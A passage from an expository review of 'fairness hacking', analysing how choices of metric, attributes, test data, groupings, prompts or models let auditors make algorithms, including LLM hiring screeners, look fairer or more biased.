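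They concede that 1,000 attributes is an illustration and argue that the problem remains with fewer attributes or fewer people, since small samples produce more extreme averages. Smaller samples do make raw gaps larger, but they don't make more gaps statistically significant, because a significance test already allows for sample size. With 10,000 people, the standard deviation would fall to 0.9 points and the largest gap to about 3, but about 50 of the 1,000 attributes would still be significant at the 5% level. In a large audit, checking whether each gap is big enough to matter would therefore expose most of these false alarms.

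As a safeguard, Meding and Hagendorff draw a confidence interval on the plots, adjusted for the number of attributes. The preprint's formula for this interval has a misprint: it multiplies the two groups' variances, $v_1$ and $v_2$, under the square root instead of adding them. The correct 95% interval extends $1.96\sqrt{v_1+v_2}$ either side of the gap. Anyone who copies the misprinted formula into code will get an interval that is much too narrow. For two groups of 50 with a 25% error rate, the margin would be 0.7 percentage points instead of 17, and about 93% of the random attributes would look significant. The intervals that Meding and Hagendorff report for real data are far too wide to have come from the misprinted formula, so the mistake is probably only in the text.

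A more serious limitation is that this simulation covers only one direction of fairness hacking, in which Alice and Bob wrongly allege bias. Meding and Hagendorff add that an outsider could point to attributes with no gap and argue that the algorithm is unbiased, but in this simulation the outsider would be right. To show how someone hides unfairness, the paper's main subject, they needed to include an attribute with a real gap. Suppose one of the thousand attributes had an error rate of 15% in one group and 35% in the other. An uncorrected test would detect that gap about two times in three, but a test with a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 attributes would detect it about one time in 20.

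### An algorithm that fails one group

The second simulation keeps one attribute and varies the metric. Meding and Hagendorff computed 12 metrics and corrected the confidence intervals for 12 tests. When the algorithm was 75% accurate for both groups, some metrics showed a gap that disfavored one group and some showed a gap that disfavored the other, but none of the gaps was significant. They then made the algorithm's accuracy differ by 0.7 between the groups. Several metrics showed a significant bias against one group, while average odds, base rates and statistical parity showed no significant bias.

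An accuracy difference of 0.7 means the algorithm is right about at most 30% of the worse-served group, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. That is worse than tossing a coin. It seems surprising that three fairness metrics could fail to detect such a large difference. The table below shows a hypothetical case with the same difference. Each group has 100 qualified and 100 unqualified people, and the algorithm is 75% accurate for group A and 5% accurate for group B.

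| Metric | Group A | Group B | Gap (B minus A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share who are qualified) | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Share of qualified people selected | 75% | 5% | −70 points |
| Share of unqualified people selected | 25% | 95% | +70 points |
| Average odds (mean of the two gaps above) | | | 0 |
| Error rate | 25% | 95% | +70 points |
| Share of selected people who are qualified | 75% | 5% | −70 points |

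Meding and Hagendorff computed their metrics with AIF360, a Python package for measuring bias, whose documentation defines the base rate as the number of truly positive cases divided by the total number of people. An algorithm's decisions can't change this figure, so it is odd to count the base rate among the metrics that "do not indicate a bias".

Average odds fails here because it averages two signed gaps, one among qualified people and one among unqualified people, and the gaps of −70 and +70 points cancel to 0. AIF360 also offers a version that averages the absolute sizes of the gaps, which would give 70 points. The documentation for both versions states that a value of 0 "indicates equality of odds", but this is true only of the absolute version. A vendor could therefore report a perfect score for this algorithm and cite the documentation in support.

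Of the three, only statistical parity reflects a real disagreement about fairness. The algorithm selects half of each group, so somebody who thinks fairness means equal selection rates has no complaint, even though it selects almost entirely the wrong people from group B. The selection rates are equal only because exactly half the people are qualified. If 30% were qualified, the same accuracies would give selection rates of 40% for group A and 68% for group B, and the group that the algorithm serves worse would appear to be favoured.

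### The medical survey data

For real data, Meding and Hagendorff used the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US survey of how people use and pay for health care. They trained a logistic regression on 90% of the records to predict whether someone uses a lot of care, which AIF360 defines in its version of the data as ten or more visits. The model was 86.4% accurate on the remaining 10%. Of its 138 input features, 134 were binary, and Meding and Hagendorff treated each of these as a sensitive attribute.

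They reported three metrics for race, each with an ordinary 95% interval and a second interval corrected for 134 attributes. The column for five attributes is not in the paper but can be calculated from the ordinary intervals.

| Metric | Gap | No correction | Corrected for 5 | Corrected for 134 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −27.5 to 3.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −11.3 to −1.5 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
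| Statistical parity | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −12.9 to −3.9 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

All three gaps are significant without a correction. After the correction for 134 attributes, only the interval for statistical parity excludes zero, but the preprint's text gives the error rate as the metric that remains significant. The table is right, because widening the uncorrected error-rate interval to allow for 134 tests gives about −13.1 to 0.3, which includes zero and matches the published interval up to rounding. Meding and Hagendorff presumably wrote "error rate" where they meant "statistical parity".

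The signs also need care because AIF360 subtracts the privileged group's figure from the unprivileged group's. If Meding and Hagendorff kept its default coding, the model predicts heavy use less often for non-white people (−8.4) and recognises a smaller share of their actual heavy users (−12.1). It also makes fewer errors about non-white people overall (−6.4), so the error-rate gap disadvantages white people. These results are compatible because a model can miss a larger share of a group's heavy users and still be wrong about a smaller share of the whole group if the group has few heavy users.

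Meding and Hagendorff describe the comparison as between white and Black people, but the dataset's race attribute is broader. A worked example for the same data, *tutorial medical expenditure*, defines the privileged group as white people who are not Hispanic and the other group as everyone else. A gap between these groups could come from how the model treats Hispanic or Asian people and be weak evidence about how it treats Black people. Someone who chose the grouping could use this to report a finding about a group the audit never examined separately.

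Meding and Hagendorff demonstrated inter-metric hacking on the same data by counting how many of the 12 metrics indicated bias against each group. For race, four indicated bias against white people and eight against Black people. For widowhood, two indicated bias against widowed people and ten against everyone else. They conclude that a malicious engineer could argue for either side by picking a metric.

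Such an engineer could do that, but the counts are weak evidence of a deep conflict. They cover only the direction of each gap, and the text doesn't give the number of significant gaps on each side. The metrics also pointed both ways in the first run of the second simulation, where the algorithm was equally accurate for both groups and the split was entirely due to chance. The 12 metrics also aren't separate pieces of evidence. They include both the false positive rate (the share of negative cases that the model wrongly labels positive) and the true negative rate (the share it correctly labels negative). These always add up to 100%, so a gap in one is the same gap in the other with the sign reversed. The 12 also include base rates, which describe the patients and not the model.

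### How a longer list hides a gap

The published intervals also make it possible to work out how many attributes an auditor would have to test before each race gap stopped being significant. Meding and Hagendorff didn't do this calculation, but it needs only their table. The ordinary interval for the error-rate gap extends 3.7 points either side of −6.4. Dividing 3.7 by 1.96 gives a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the gap is about 3.4 standard errors from zero and has a p-value of about 0.0007. A Bonferroni correction for $m$ attributes requires a p-value below $0.05/m$, so the gap remains significant as long as

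$$m < \frac{0.05}{0.0007} \approx 70$$

The published figures are rounded, so the true limit could be anywhere from about 55 to 95. Anywhere in that range, an auditor who corrects for five attributes, say race, sex, age, disability and marital status, would report a significant error-rate gap by race, while one who corrects for all 134 would report no significant gap with the same model, patients and metric.

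Of the other two metrics, the equal-opportunity gap has a p-value of about 0.044, so it is no longer significant once the auditor corrects for two attributes. The statistical-parity gap (the difference in selection rates) has a p-value of about one in a million and would stay significant after a correction for tens of thousands. An auditor who wants to report no significant gap by race could therefore use the error rate with a long list of attributes, or equal opportunity with almost any list, but could not hide the gap in selection rates this way.

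Most of the 134 attributes have no obvious place in a discrimination audit. The features in AIF360's version of the survey include region, arthritis, joint pain, high blood pressure and difficulty walking, alongside race and sex. People with chronic illnesses can be expected to see doctors more often, so an accurate model would predict heavy use for them more often. Meding and Hagendorff themselves write that only protected or sensitive attributes matter in discussions of fairness. If they had applied that rule before dividing alpha, their correction would have been much milder and the error-rate gap would probably have remained significant.

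They could fairly reply that they included every binary attribute to illustrate the method, and that a real auditor should choose the attributes in advance on ethical and legal grounds, as they recommend. But the protection then depends on whoever chooses the attributes, because a correction takes the number of tests as given. After correction, the error-rate gap would no longer be significant, whether an auditor tested all 134 attributes to be thorough or to hide the gap.

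### Which fairness criteria can hold together

Meding and Hagendorff describe inter-metric hacking as the inverse of the "impossibility theorem", by which they mean a three-way conflict between equal selection rates, equal error rates and predictive parity. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a different theorem, which concerns scores, such as a 30% risk of reoffending, and does not involve equal selection rates.

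Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can meet three conditions at once only if the algorithm predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates. The first condition is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that 30% of the people in each group who receive a score of 30% are positive cases. The other two are that positive cases have the same average score in both groups and that negative cases do too.

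The reason takes only a little algebra. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, $y$ the average score of its positive cases and $x$ the average score of its negative cases. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

$$p\,y + (1-p)\,x = p \quad\text{or}\quad (1-p)\,x = p\,(1-y)$$

The other two conditions require $x$ and $y$ to be the same in both groups. If the groups have different values of $p$, the equation can hold for both only when $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, which is perfect prediction.

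Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a companion result for yes-or-no decisions. Let PPV be the share of selected people who are truly positive, FNR the share of positive people whom the algorithm misses and FPR the share of negative people it wrongly selects. Then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

The formula comes from counting the people the algorithm selects. In a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$, it correctly selects $pN(1-\text{FNR})$. Multiplying this by $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ gives the number it wrongly selects, and dividing that number by the $(1-p)N$ negative people gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For the COMPAS risk score, Chouldechova found reoffending rates of 51% among Black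 defendants and 39% among white defendants, so equal PPV and FNR would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

The first hypothetical company shows the conflict on a smaller scale. Suppose its algorithm had advanced 4 unqualified women instead of 2. Then 90% of the advancing applicants of each sex would be qualified (45 of 50 men and 36 of 40 women), and 75% of the qualified applicants of each sex would still advance. But the algorithm would advance 5 of 40 unqualified men (12.5%) and 4 of 52 unqualified women (7.7%). Removing that gap would create a gap in another metric.

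Meding and Hagendorff infer that at most two of their three criteria can hold at once, so at least one metric must disagree with the other two. "At most two" is true but too generous. When base rates differ, each pair of criteria generally conflicts as well. Write $s$ for the selection rate, TPR for the share of qualified people selected (which is $1-\text{FNR}$) and FOR for the share of rejected people who are qualified. Two identities hold in any group:

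$$s = p\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}$$

$$p = s\cdot\text{PPV} + (1-s)\cdot\text{FOR}$$

The first identity implies that groups with equal error rates and different base rates can have equal selection rates only if TPR equals FPR. The algorithm then selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, so it is useless. The second identity implies that groups with equal selection rates and full predictive parity (equal PPV and equal FOR) must have equal base rates. Chouldechova's formula shows that groups with different base rates cannot have both equal error rates and predictive parity unless the algorithm makes no false positives or selects nobody who is qualified. Full predictive parity rules out those exceptions too, apart from perfect prediction. When base rates differ, an imperfect but useful algorithm can therefore satisfy at most one of the three criteria exactly.

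Weaker versions of the criteria are easier to satisfy together. In the altered example, the company passes equal opportunity, which is half of the equal-error-rates criterion, and equal PPV, which is half of predictive parity. It could announce that its algorithm is fair on two recognised metrics and leave out the halves it fails, which are the false positive rate and the share of rejected applicants who are qualified (30% of rejected men and 20% of rejected women).

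A small sample would help the company even more. In the altered example, the selection rates are 50% and 40% and the false positive rates are 12.5% and 7.7%, but none of the gaps is statistically significant (every p-value is above 0.15). The company could truthfully report no significant violation of any of the three criteria, even though no useful but imperfect algorithm can satisfy all three when 60% of men and 48% of women are qualified.

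The theorems imply that someone trying to show that an algorithm is unfair can find a failed criterion in almost every audit. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that, outside the two special cases, any assignment of risk scores is open to natural criticisms of bias, and that this is equally true when people make the decisions. A failed criterion alone therefore can't distinguish a bad algorithm from a good one that serves groups with different base rates.

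The theorems don't guarantee that the failure will be large. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a score can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. If the groups' base rates differ by a point or two, the unavoidable gaps may be small, so an auditor who finds a large gap can't attribute it to the theorems.

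The theorems also don't explain the second simulation, although Meding and Hagendorff present it as the inverse of the theorems. They assigned the attribute at random and found no difference in base rates, and with equal base rates all the criteria can hold together. The metrics disagreed because the algorithm was far less accurate for one group and some metrics can't detect that. A better algorithm would have removed this disagreement, but not one caused by different base rates.

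### Whether choosing the metric is p-hacking

Meding and Hagendorff are right that the second simulation, as run, is not classic p-hacking, because the accuracy difference is real and the intervals already allow for 12 tests. Classic p-hacking turns noise into a finding that usually disappears when the study is repeated. A vendor who reports equal selection rates for the simulated algorithm is reporting a true figure, which would hold up in a sample of a million. Readers would be wrong, though, to take that figure as proof that the algorithm is fair.

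But searching through metrics can also be classic p-hacking. With 12 independent metrics and a fair algorithm, the chance of at least one significant gap at the 5% level would be 46%. The metrics overlap, so the real figure is probably lower, but it is still above 5%. Meding and Hagendorff evidently accept this, since they divided alpha by 12. A claimant who tries a dozen metrics on a small dataset and reports only the one that shows a significant gap has p-hacked, whatever one thinks about theories of fairness.

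They also argued that statistics alone can't rank the metrics, which are "equally valid" from a statistical viewpoint. Chouldechova similarly calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Some metrics can still suit a particular audit better than others. She sets equal selection rates aside for predictions of reoffending because they are hard to justify there, but notes that they suit hiring and admissions, where the law may require them. According to *Beyond Base Metric* (2026), different definitions of fairness may lead to different conclusions, each legitimate in some context, and auditors must match the metric to the conception of fairness they have in mind.

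Meding and Hagendorff come close to this position in their conclusion, where they deny that fairness metrics all have the same status once one considers the moral assumptions behind them. Some inter-metric hacking is therefore easier to identify than the phrase "equally valid" suggests. A reader can reject a base rate as evidence about an algorithm, or a signed average that cancels two 70-point gaps, without settling on a theory of justice. Hacking is harder to identify when the reported metric is defensible but the auditor chose it because of the result, since the published number would look the same if the auditor had chosen the metric before seeing the data.

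### From a demonstration to actual practice

The caption to the medical results calls them "fairness hacking in the wild". The data are real, but Meding and Hagendorff trained the model, chose the attributes and computed the metrics themselves, and no company used the model. The reanalysis shows that someone could report a misleading result from an ordinary dataset. It doesn't estimate how often auditors do so, and because Meding and Hagendorff published all the figures, it can't show whether readers would notice if some were left out.

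The medical results also come from one classifier and one random tenth of the records. If the true equal-opportunity gap were the −12.1 points they measured, a new test set of the same size would give a significant result only about half the time. Their demonstration that correction removes the gap therefore rests on a barely significant result.

One of their recommendations goes beyond their evidence. They suggest that newer datasets reduce the opportunities for intra-metric hacking, which involves choosing among attributes, and cite an appendix plot based on Folktables, a dataset drawn from US census surveys. But the plot compares metrics for only one attribute, race, so it can't show whether the newer data leave fewer attributes to exploit.

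To count how often auditors hack their results, researchers would have to compare what auditors computed with what they published. Meding and Hagendorff point out that selective reporting is hard to detect because companies keep many algorithms proprietary. A shortage of proven cases and a demonstration that hacking is possible are therefore both weak evidence of how common the practice is.

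## Experiments: changing the test data, the groupings, the prompts or the model

An auditor can keep the metric and the sensitive attribute fixed and still change the result by choosing different test data, grouping people differently or, with a language model, rewording the prompt. Several research teams have varied these choices and published all the results. Their experiments show how much freedom an investigator has to select a result, but not how often investigators do so.

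### One model, 28 evaluations

In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) train models to predict whether a person has public health insurance, using US census data on people under 65 who earn less than $30,000 a year. They measure fairness with the equalized odds difference by race, which compares two rates across racial groups: the share of people with public insurance whom the model correctly labels as having it, and the share of people without it whom the model wrongly labels as having it. The score is the largest gap between any two groups on either rate. A score of 0 means that every group has the same rates, and 1 is the worst possible score.

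Simson and colleagues first listed nine decisions that a developer makes when building such a model, such as which features to leave out, how to group ages and which type of model to train. Each decision had two to five options, and they trained a model for every combination:

$$4\times5\times2\times4\times4\times2\times4\times4\times3 = 61{,}440$$

They then evaluated each model in 28 ways (2 × 2 × 7) without changing its predictions. They either compared nine racial groups separately or compared white people with everyone else. They either kept all groups in the test data or removed any small groups that the developer had dropped from the training data. They used either the full test set or one of six subsets, such as a single county or only US citizens.

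For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores were at least 0.9 apart, and for 5.80% they were 1 and 0. The table shows the scores for one model with a typical spread. The model's developer had dropped the two smallest groups from training.

| Test data | White people against everyone else | Separate groups, two smallest dropped | All nine groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
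| Largest region | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Region with the highest share of white people | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Los Angeles | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| San Francisco | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Military excluded | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Non-citizens excluded | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.65 |

A vendor could report a score of 0.02 for this model and a critic could report 0.64, using the same metric and the same predictions for the same people. The engineer in Meding and Hagendorff's example, by contrast, switched metrics. Simson and colleagues write that the model can reach a perfect 0, but the lowest score they show for it is 0.02.

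### How much of the spread is noise

The scores have no confidence intervals, and some of the groups are tiny. The two smallest together make up about 0.33% of the training data, yet dropping them from the full test set nearly halves the typical model's score, from 0.64 to 0.33.

The smallest group is only 0.01% of the training data. If a group has one insured person in the test set, the model's success rate for insured people in that group can only be 0% or 100%. Suppose a fair model recognises half of the insured people in every group, and two groups have one insured person each. Half the time, the model will recognise one of these two people and miss the other, and its score will be 1.00.

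A metric that reports only the largest gap between groups makes this worse. Nine groups form 36 pairs, so comparing two rates gives 72 gaps. If each group had 50 insured people and the model had the same 50% chance of recognising each of them, the largest gap in that rate would still average about 0.21. Using this metric without an uncertainty interval therefore resembles searching the groups for a gap to report.

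Another result suggests noise. When Simson and colleagues evaluated all 61,440 models in the same way, with nine groups and the full test set, how the developer had split the data into training and test sets had the most influence on the scores. The split explained 37.5% of the variation, and its interaction with the cutoff for a positive prediction explained another 31.3%. This surprised the researchers. The most likely explanation is that each split puts different members of the tiny groups into the test set, and those few people determine the score. Repeating the analysis with five other random seeds gave a similar overall spread, but noise would also produce a similar spread.

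Noise probably doesn't explain all of the difference between the scores, because merging eight groups into "everyone else" can hide real gaps that point in opposite directions, and the score was still 0.33 after the two smallest groups were removed. Without the size of each group and an uncertainty interval for each gap, a reader can't tell whether the score of 0.02 masks discrimination or the score of 0.64 is due to chance.

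Some of the 28 evaluations are also easy to criticise. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage dropping small groups, and few readers would accept a test in one region as evidence about a whole state. But even an honest auditor has to decide whether to compare nine groups or two, and that decision alone moved the typical model's score from 0.02 to 0.64. The experiment covers one prediction task, so the 94.51% figure is weak evidence about other systems, especially those with only two large groups.

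### D-hacking: choosing among models

Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, studied a developer who chooses among models rather than evaluations. D-hacking, short for discrimination hacking, means picking the model that looks least discriminatory on a particular sample. It can happen by accident, because retraining a model on slightly different data can change its fairness score considerably.

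They trained four common types of model on 2,754 mortgage applications from Boston and on German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. During training, they used software meant to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women. They did this for ten random splits of each dataset, training on 80% of the records and testing on the other 20%. The table compares each type's average gap over the ten splits with its gap on the split where logistic regression did best.

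| Model type | Boston, average | Boston, selected split | German Credit, average | German Credit, selected split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.61% | 12.79% | 8.92% | 6.27% |
| Logistic regression | 20.08% | 6.74% | 9.22% | 0.80% |
| Random forest | 9.47% | 10.92% | 8.59% | 3.59% |
| Support vector machine | 9.01% | 8.40% | 8.13% | 5.01% |

On the Boston data, logistic regression had about twice the average gap of the other model types, but a developer who ran only the selected split would have ranked it the fairest. Its accuracy on that split was 92.56%, close to its average of 92.27%, so the developer could not have told from accuracy that the split was unusual.

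The German Credit result is weaker evidence. The four averages are within about one point of each other, and each test set had only 200 people. If a third of them were women and a model approved three-quarters of applicants, a model with no real gap would still show an average gap of about 5 points by chance. The 0.80% gap clearly came from a favourable split, but the data don't establish that logistic regression was the least fair type of model.

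Luck in the test sample is a less convincing explanation for the Boston result. Each test set had about 551 applications. Even if only a fifth came from women, with 90% approved, the gap would have a standard error of about 3 points, far less than the drop from 20.08% to 6.74%. But each split also produced a newly trained model, so the 20.08% is an average over ten different logistic regressions, and the one that scored 6.74% may really have been fairer than the other nine. Black and colleagues don't report testing that model on new applications, which they would have needed to do to find out. Their result shows that the training method is unstable, but it doesn't show that the selected model would have a 20-point gap in use.

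A second set of experiments took models trained and tested in Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and tested them again in a more rural part of the region. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.69% to 30.63%. The random forest had the smallest gap in Suffolk County (1.02%, against 1.12% for the support vector machine), but in the rural area the support vector machine had a smaller gap than the random forest (2.68% against 5.94%). The reported accuracies are consistent with a Suffolk test set of only 127 applications, far too few to distinguish 1.02% from 1.12%.

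The same experiment with income predictions used much larger samples. For logistic regression, the gap was 3.52% in California and 9.66% in Tennessee. For the support vector machine, it was 3.26% in California and 11.48% in Tennessee. Each test included thousands of people, so these differences of 6 and 8 points can't plausibly be due to chance. A developer who knows that a product will be sold in Tennessee could therefore test it in California and truthfully report a small gap.

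### Why choosing a model differs from choosing what to report

Unlike selective reporting, which changes only what readers know about an existing model, choosing a different model changes decisions such as who gets a loan. Searching for a fairer model can be good, and US discrimination law encourages it. A company can be liable for a practice with a disparate impact if a less discriminatory alternative would have met the same business need.

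Using the same sample to choose a model and to report its fairness tends to make the model look fairer than it is. Suppose ten models all have a true fairness gap of 10 points, and the test sample adds random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The model that looks fairest will have a measured gap of about 5.4 points on average, but its gap on new data will average 10. If the true gaps also vary between models, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the model that looks fairest will have an average measured gap of about 3.5 points and an average true gap of about 6.7, so about half of its apparent improvement over the average model is real.

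Testing the chosen model once on fresh data exposes a low unfairness score that arose by chance. This works less well against selective reporting, because a vendor who compares white people with everyone else to get a low score will probably get one on fresh data too.

Black and colleagues are concerned only with models that appear fairer than they are. A developer who chooses and deploys a model would normally gain nothing by making it look discriminatory. A rejected applicant can choose which groups to compare but not which model the company uses. Black and colleagues also point out that US courts have long checked whether plaintiffs' statistics are robust, mainly to screen out weak claims, and argue that companies claiming fairness should face similar scrutiny. In research, model selection could still be used to make bias look worse, because someone promoting a new method for removing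 bias could pick an unusually unfair model as the baseline.

### Language models: conflicting audits of hiring

Auditors of language models usually give a model applications that are identical except for a name or some other sign of race or sex. They write the applications, the instructions and the question themselves, so they have more choices to make than in an audit of past decisions. Published audits have produced conflicting results even about which groups the models favour.

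*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. The test used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. According to *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026), the models favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of 27 comparisons, one for each pairing of model and occupation, and favoured white men's names over Black men's in all 27.

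*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found gaps in the opposite direction. Karvonen and Marks asked chat models whether to interview a candidate, and every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, Black and white candidates had nearly equal interview rates. When they added Meta's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points, and the gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11.

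Karvonen and Marks found no measurable gap when the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering. The gap returned when they told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For this test they replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone, with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description caused the gap, but removing those phrases left it about the same size.

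The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. They tested different kinds of model on different tasks. One used an embedding model, which ranks texts by similarity and, in this setup, receives no warning about discrimination. The figures also measure different things, since the 85.1% is the share of comparisons that favoured white-associated names, however small each gap was, and the 11 points is the size of one gap.

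Karvonen and Marks provide better evidence that testers could choose which result to report, because they changed the prompt while keeping the models and résumés the same. A vendor could truthfully report the near-zero gap from the simple prompt, although an employer would probably use a prompt closer to the detailed ones. Even the detailed prompts usually lacked a full job description, so neither result shows what a real hiring system would do.

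Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, instead kept the prompt fixed and changed the model. Each of 14 models evaluated 24,024 pairs of candidates for real job postings. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, called back candidates with white-associated names 2.12 points more often than those with Black-associated names (95% interval 1.82 to 2.43). None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-associated names. Nine significantly favoured Black-associated names, by up to 3.01 points, and seven of those results remained significant after a Bonferroni correction.

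With this many pairs, noise can't explain the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the later models. Gao and colleagues describe it as a reversal between generations, but the older generation consists of one model. By choosing which model to test, someone can use the same prompt to argue either that "AI" discriminates against Black applicants or that it doesn't.

### Rating, ranking and obvious tests

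In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) attributed much of the disagreement between audits to the format of the question. Fourteen models judged 600 fictional requests for financial aid. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When they ranked several requests together, Asian claimants came 0.067 places behind white claimants, and there was no clear effect for Black claimants.

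Asian claimants are the only group with statistically significant results in both directions, and both effects are very small. Format also can't explain all the earlier disagreement. Lukk lists six earlier audits in which models judged one person at a time, yet two found that the models favoured women and minorities and four found the opposite.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They used five models, fixed their main test in advance and allowed ties in the rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. Such corrections make null results easier to get, so their upper limit on the effect in hiring is more useful. It rules out a ranking penalty as large as the 0.067 places that Lukk found. Their estimates for lending and triage were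 too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size.

Their ratings still slightly favoured Black-associated names in hiring, by 0.047 points, and the interval just excluded zero before correction. When they gave Lukk's original aid requests to their own models, the effects had the same direction as before, but neither was significant. The original reversal may therefore depend on something about the aid requests or on forcing models to rank without ties. It could also be noise, since the effects are so small.

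Models may also respond differently when the purpose of a test is obvious. Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among requests that differed only in the claimant's name. The typical model split the money equally every time, and the average race gap was $36. When the requests also contained different stories, which disguised the test, the gap rose to $121. Lukk concludes that obvious tests understate bias. But part of the increase could be noise, because both figures average the absolute size of each model's gap. Random differences between stories would raise that average even if race had no effect, whereas an equal split always produces a gap of zero.

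As a control, Vohra and Ravikiran compared applicants who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and their models tied every group of these too. The models may therefore treat applicants equally in an obvious test because the applications are otherwise identical, not because the test concerns race. Either way, a vendor who wants a result that shows no bias has a reason to test such applications side by side.

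### Names, dialects and what the model has to answer

Auditors also choose how to signal race or sex. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled race through first names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label such as "Black male". In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues produced race gaps in opposite directions, with 95% intervals that didn't overlap. The count for sex was also eight of nine.

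Noise is unlikely to explain so many reversals. A better explanation is that the cues test different things. Translating a request into African American Vernacular English changes its vocabulary and grammar as well as the user's apparent race. Names change the request less, but the models often didn't connect them with race. When asked to infer the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified users with Black-associated names as Black in only 8.6% to 35.6% of cases, depending on the list of names, compared with 99.3% for explicit labels. An audit that uses names may therefore find no gap because the model rarely infers the user's race. Someone who wants a non-significant result could exploit this by choosing names, although names are the right test if real users reveal only their names.

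Tonneau and colleagues estimate that an audit with a single cue would find a gap in the opposite direction from most of their cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for sex. They treated the majority direction as correct, but a different set of cues could have produced the opposite majority.

The output measured in an audit can matter as much as the cue. Lukk describes an earlier study by Nghiem and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B preferred women when choosing among job candidates but assigned them lower salaries. Later audits show a similar split. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested called back women more often than men, by up to 5.80 points. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, with each model acting as a regular recruiter or a senior expert. The male version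 got a higher average salary in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

That salary gap came from the descriptions as well as the names, because the male versions included words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues also ran a smaller test on 300 résumés with the same descriptions for both sexes. The male name, title and pronouns then raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. An auditor could include the stereotyped descriptions to get a larger gap, or leave them out and use the senior expert role to get a smaller one.

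Small changes in wording can also change individual answers. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), a test of social bias in language models, five equivalent phrasings changed 17.1% of the models' selections. But an apparent effect of wording can come from a mistake in the audit. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their hiring instructions, Black-associated names seemed to lose 0.32 rating points relative to white-associated ones. This happened because the Black-associated names in their subsample were on weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect shrank to about 0.01 points. An auditor hoping to find discrimination would have had little reason to look for that mistake.

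An auditor can also choose the comparison group. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to the same résumés without them. For one underqualified candidate, a Gemini model gave lower scores to the Black, Hispanic and white versions than to the nameless one. An auditor could truthfully report that adding a Black-associated name lowered the score, and leave out that a white-associated name did too.

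## Other sciences: wanted null results and many analysts on one dataset

The best evidence of how often researchers withhold unwelcome significant results comes from fields where they routinely hope to find no difference and where the share of significant results expected by chance is known in advance.

### Randomised groups that look too similar

In many animal species, larger males attract more females, so a difference in body size between the treated and untreated groups could distort a test of whether testosterone helps males find mates. Even after perfect random assignment, about 5% of comparisons between the groups will be significant, and a reviewer may treat such a difference as a flaw in the experiment.

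Chuard and colleagues preregistered a study of 1,805 articles published between 1990 and 2018 in three leading behavioural ecology journals. Of these, 250 contained usable tests of whether experimental groups differed in something the experimenters had not manipulated. Only four of the 250 (1.6%) reported a significant difference, whereas a 5% rate would give 12 or 13. Four or fewer would occur by chance about once in 200 times (P = 0.005). The true shortage is probably larger, because the articles contained two tests each on average, and two independent tests have nearly a 10% chance of producing at least one significant result. When they drew one test at random from each article, usually only two of the 250 were significant.

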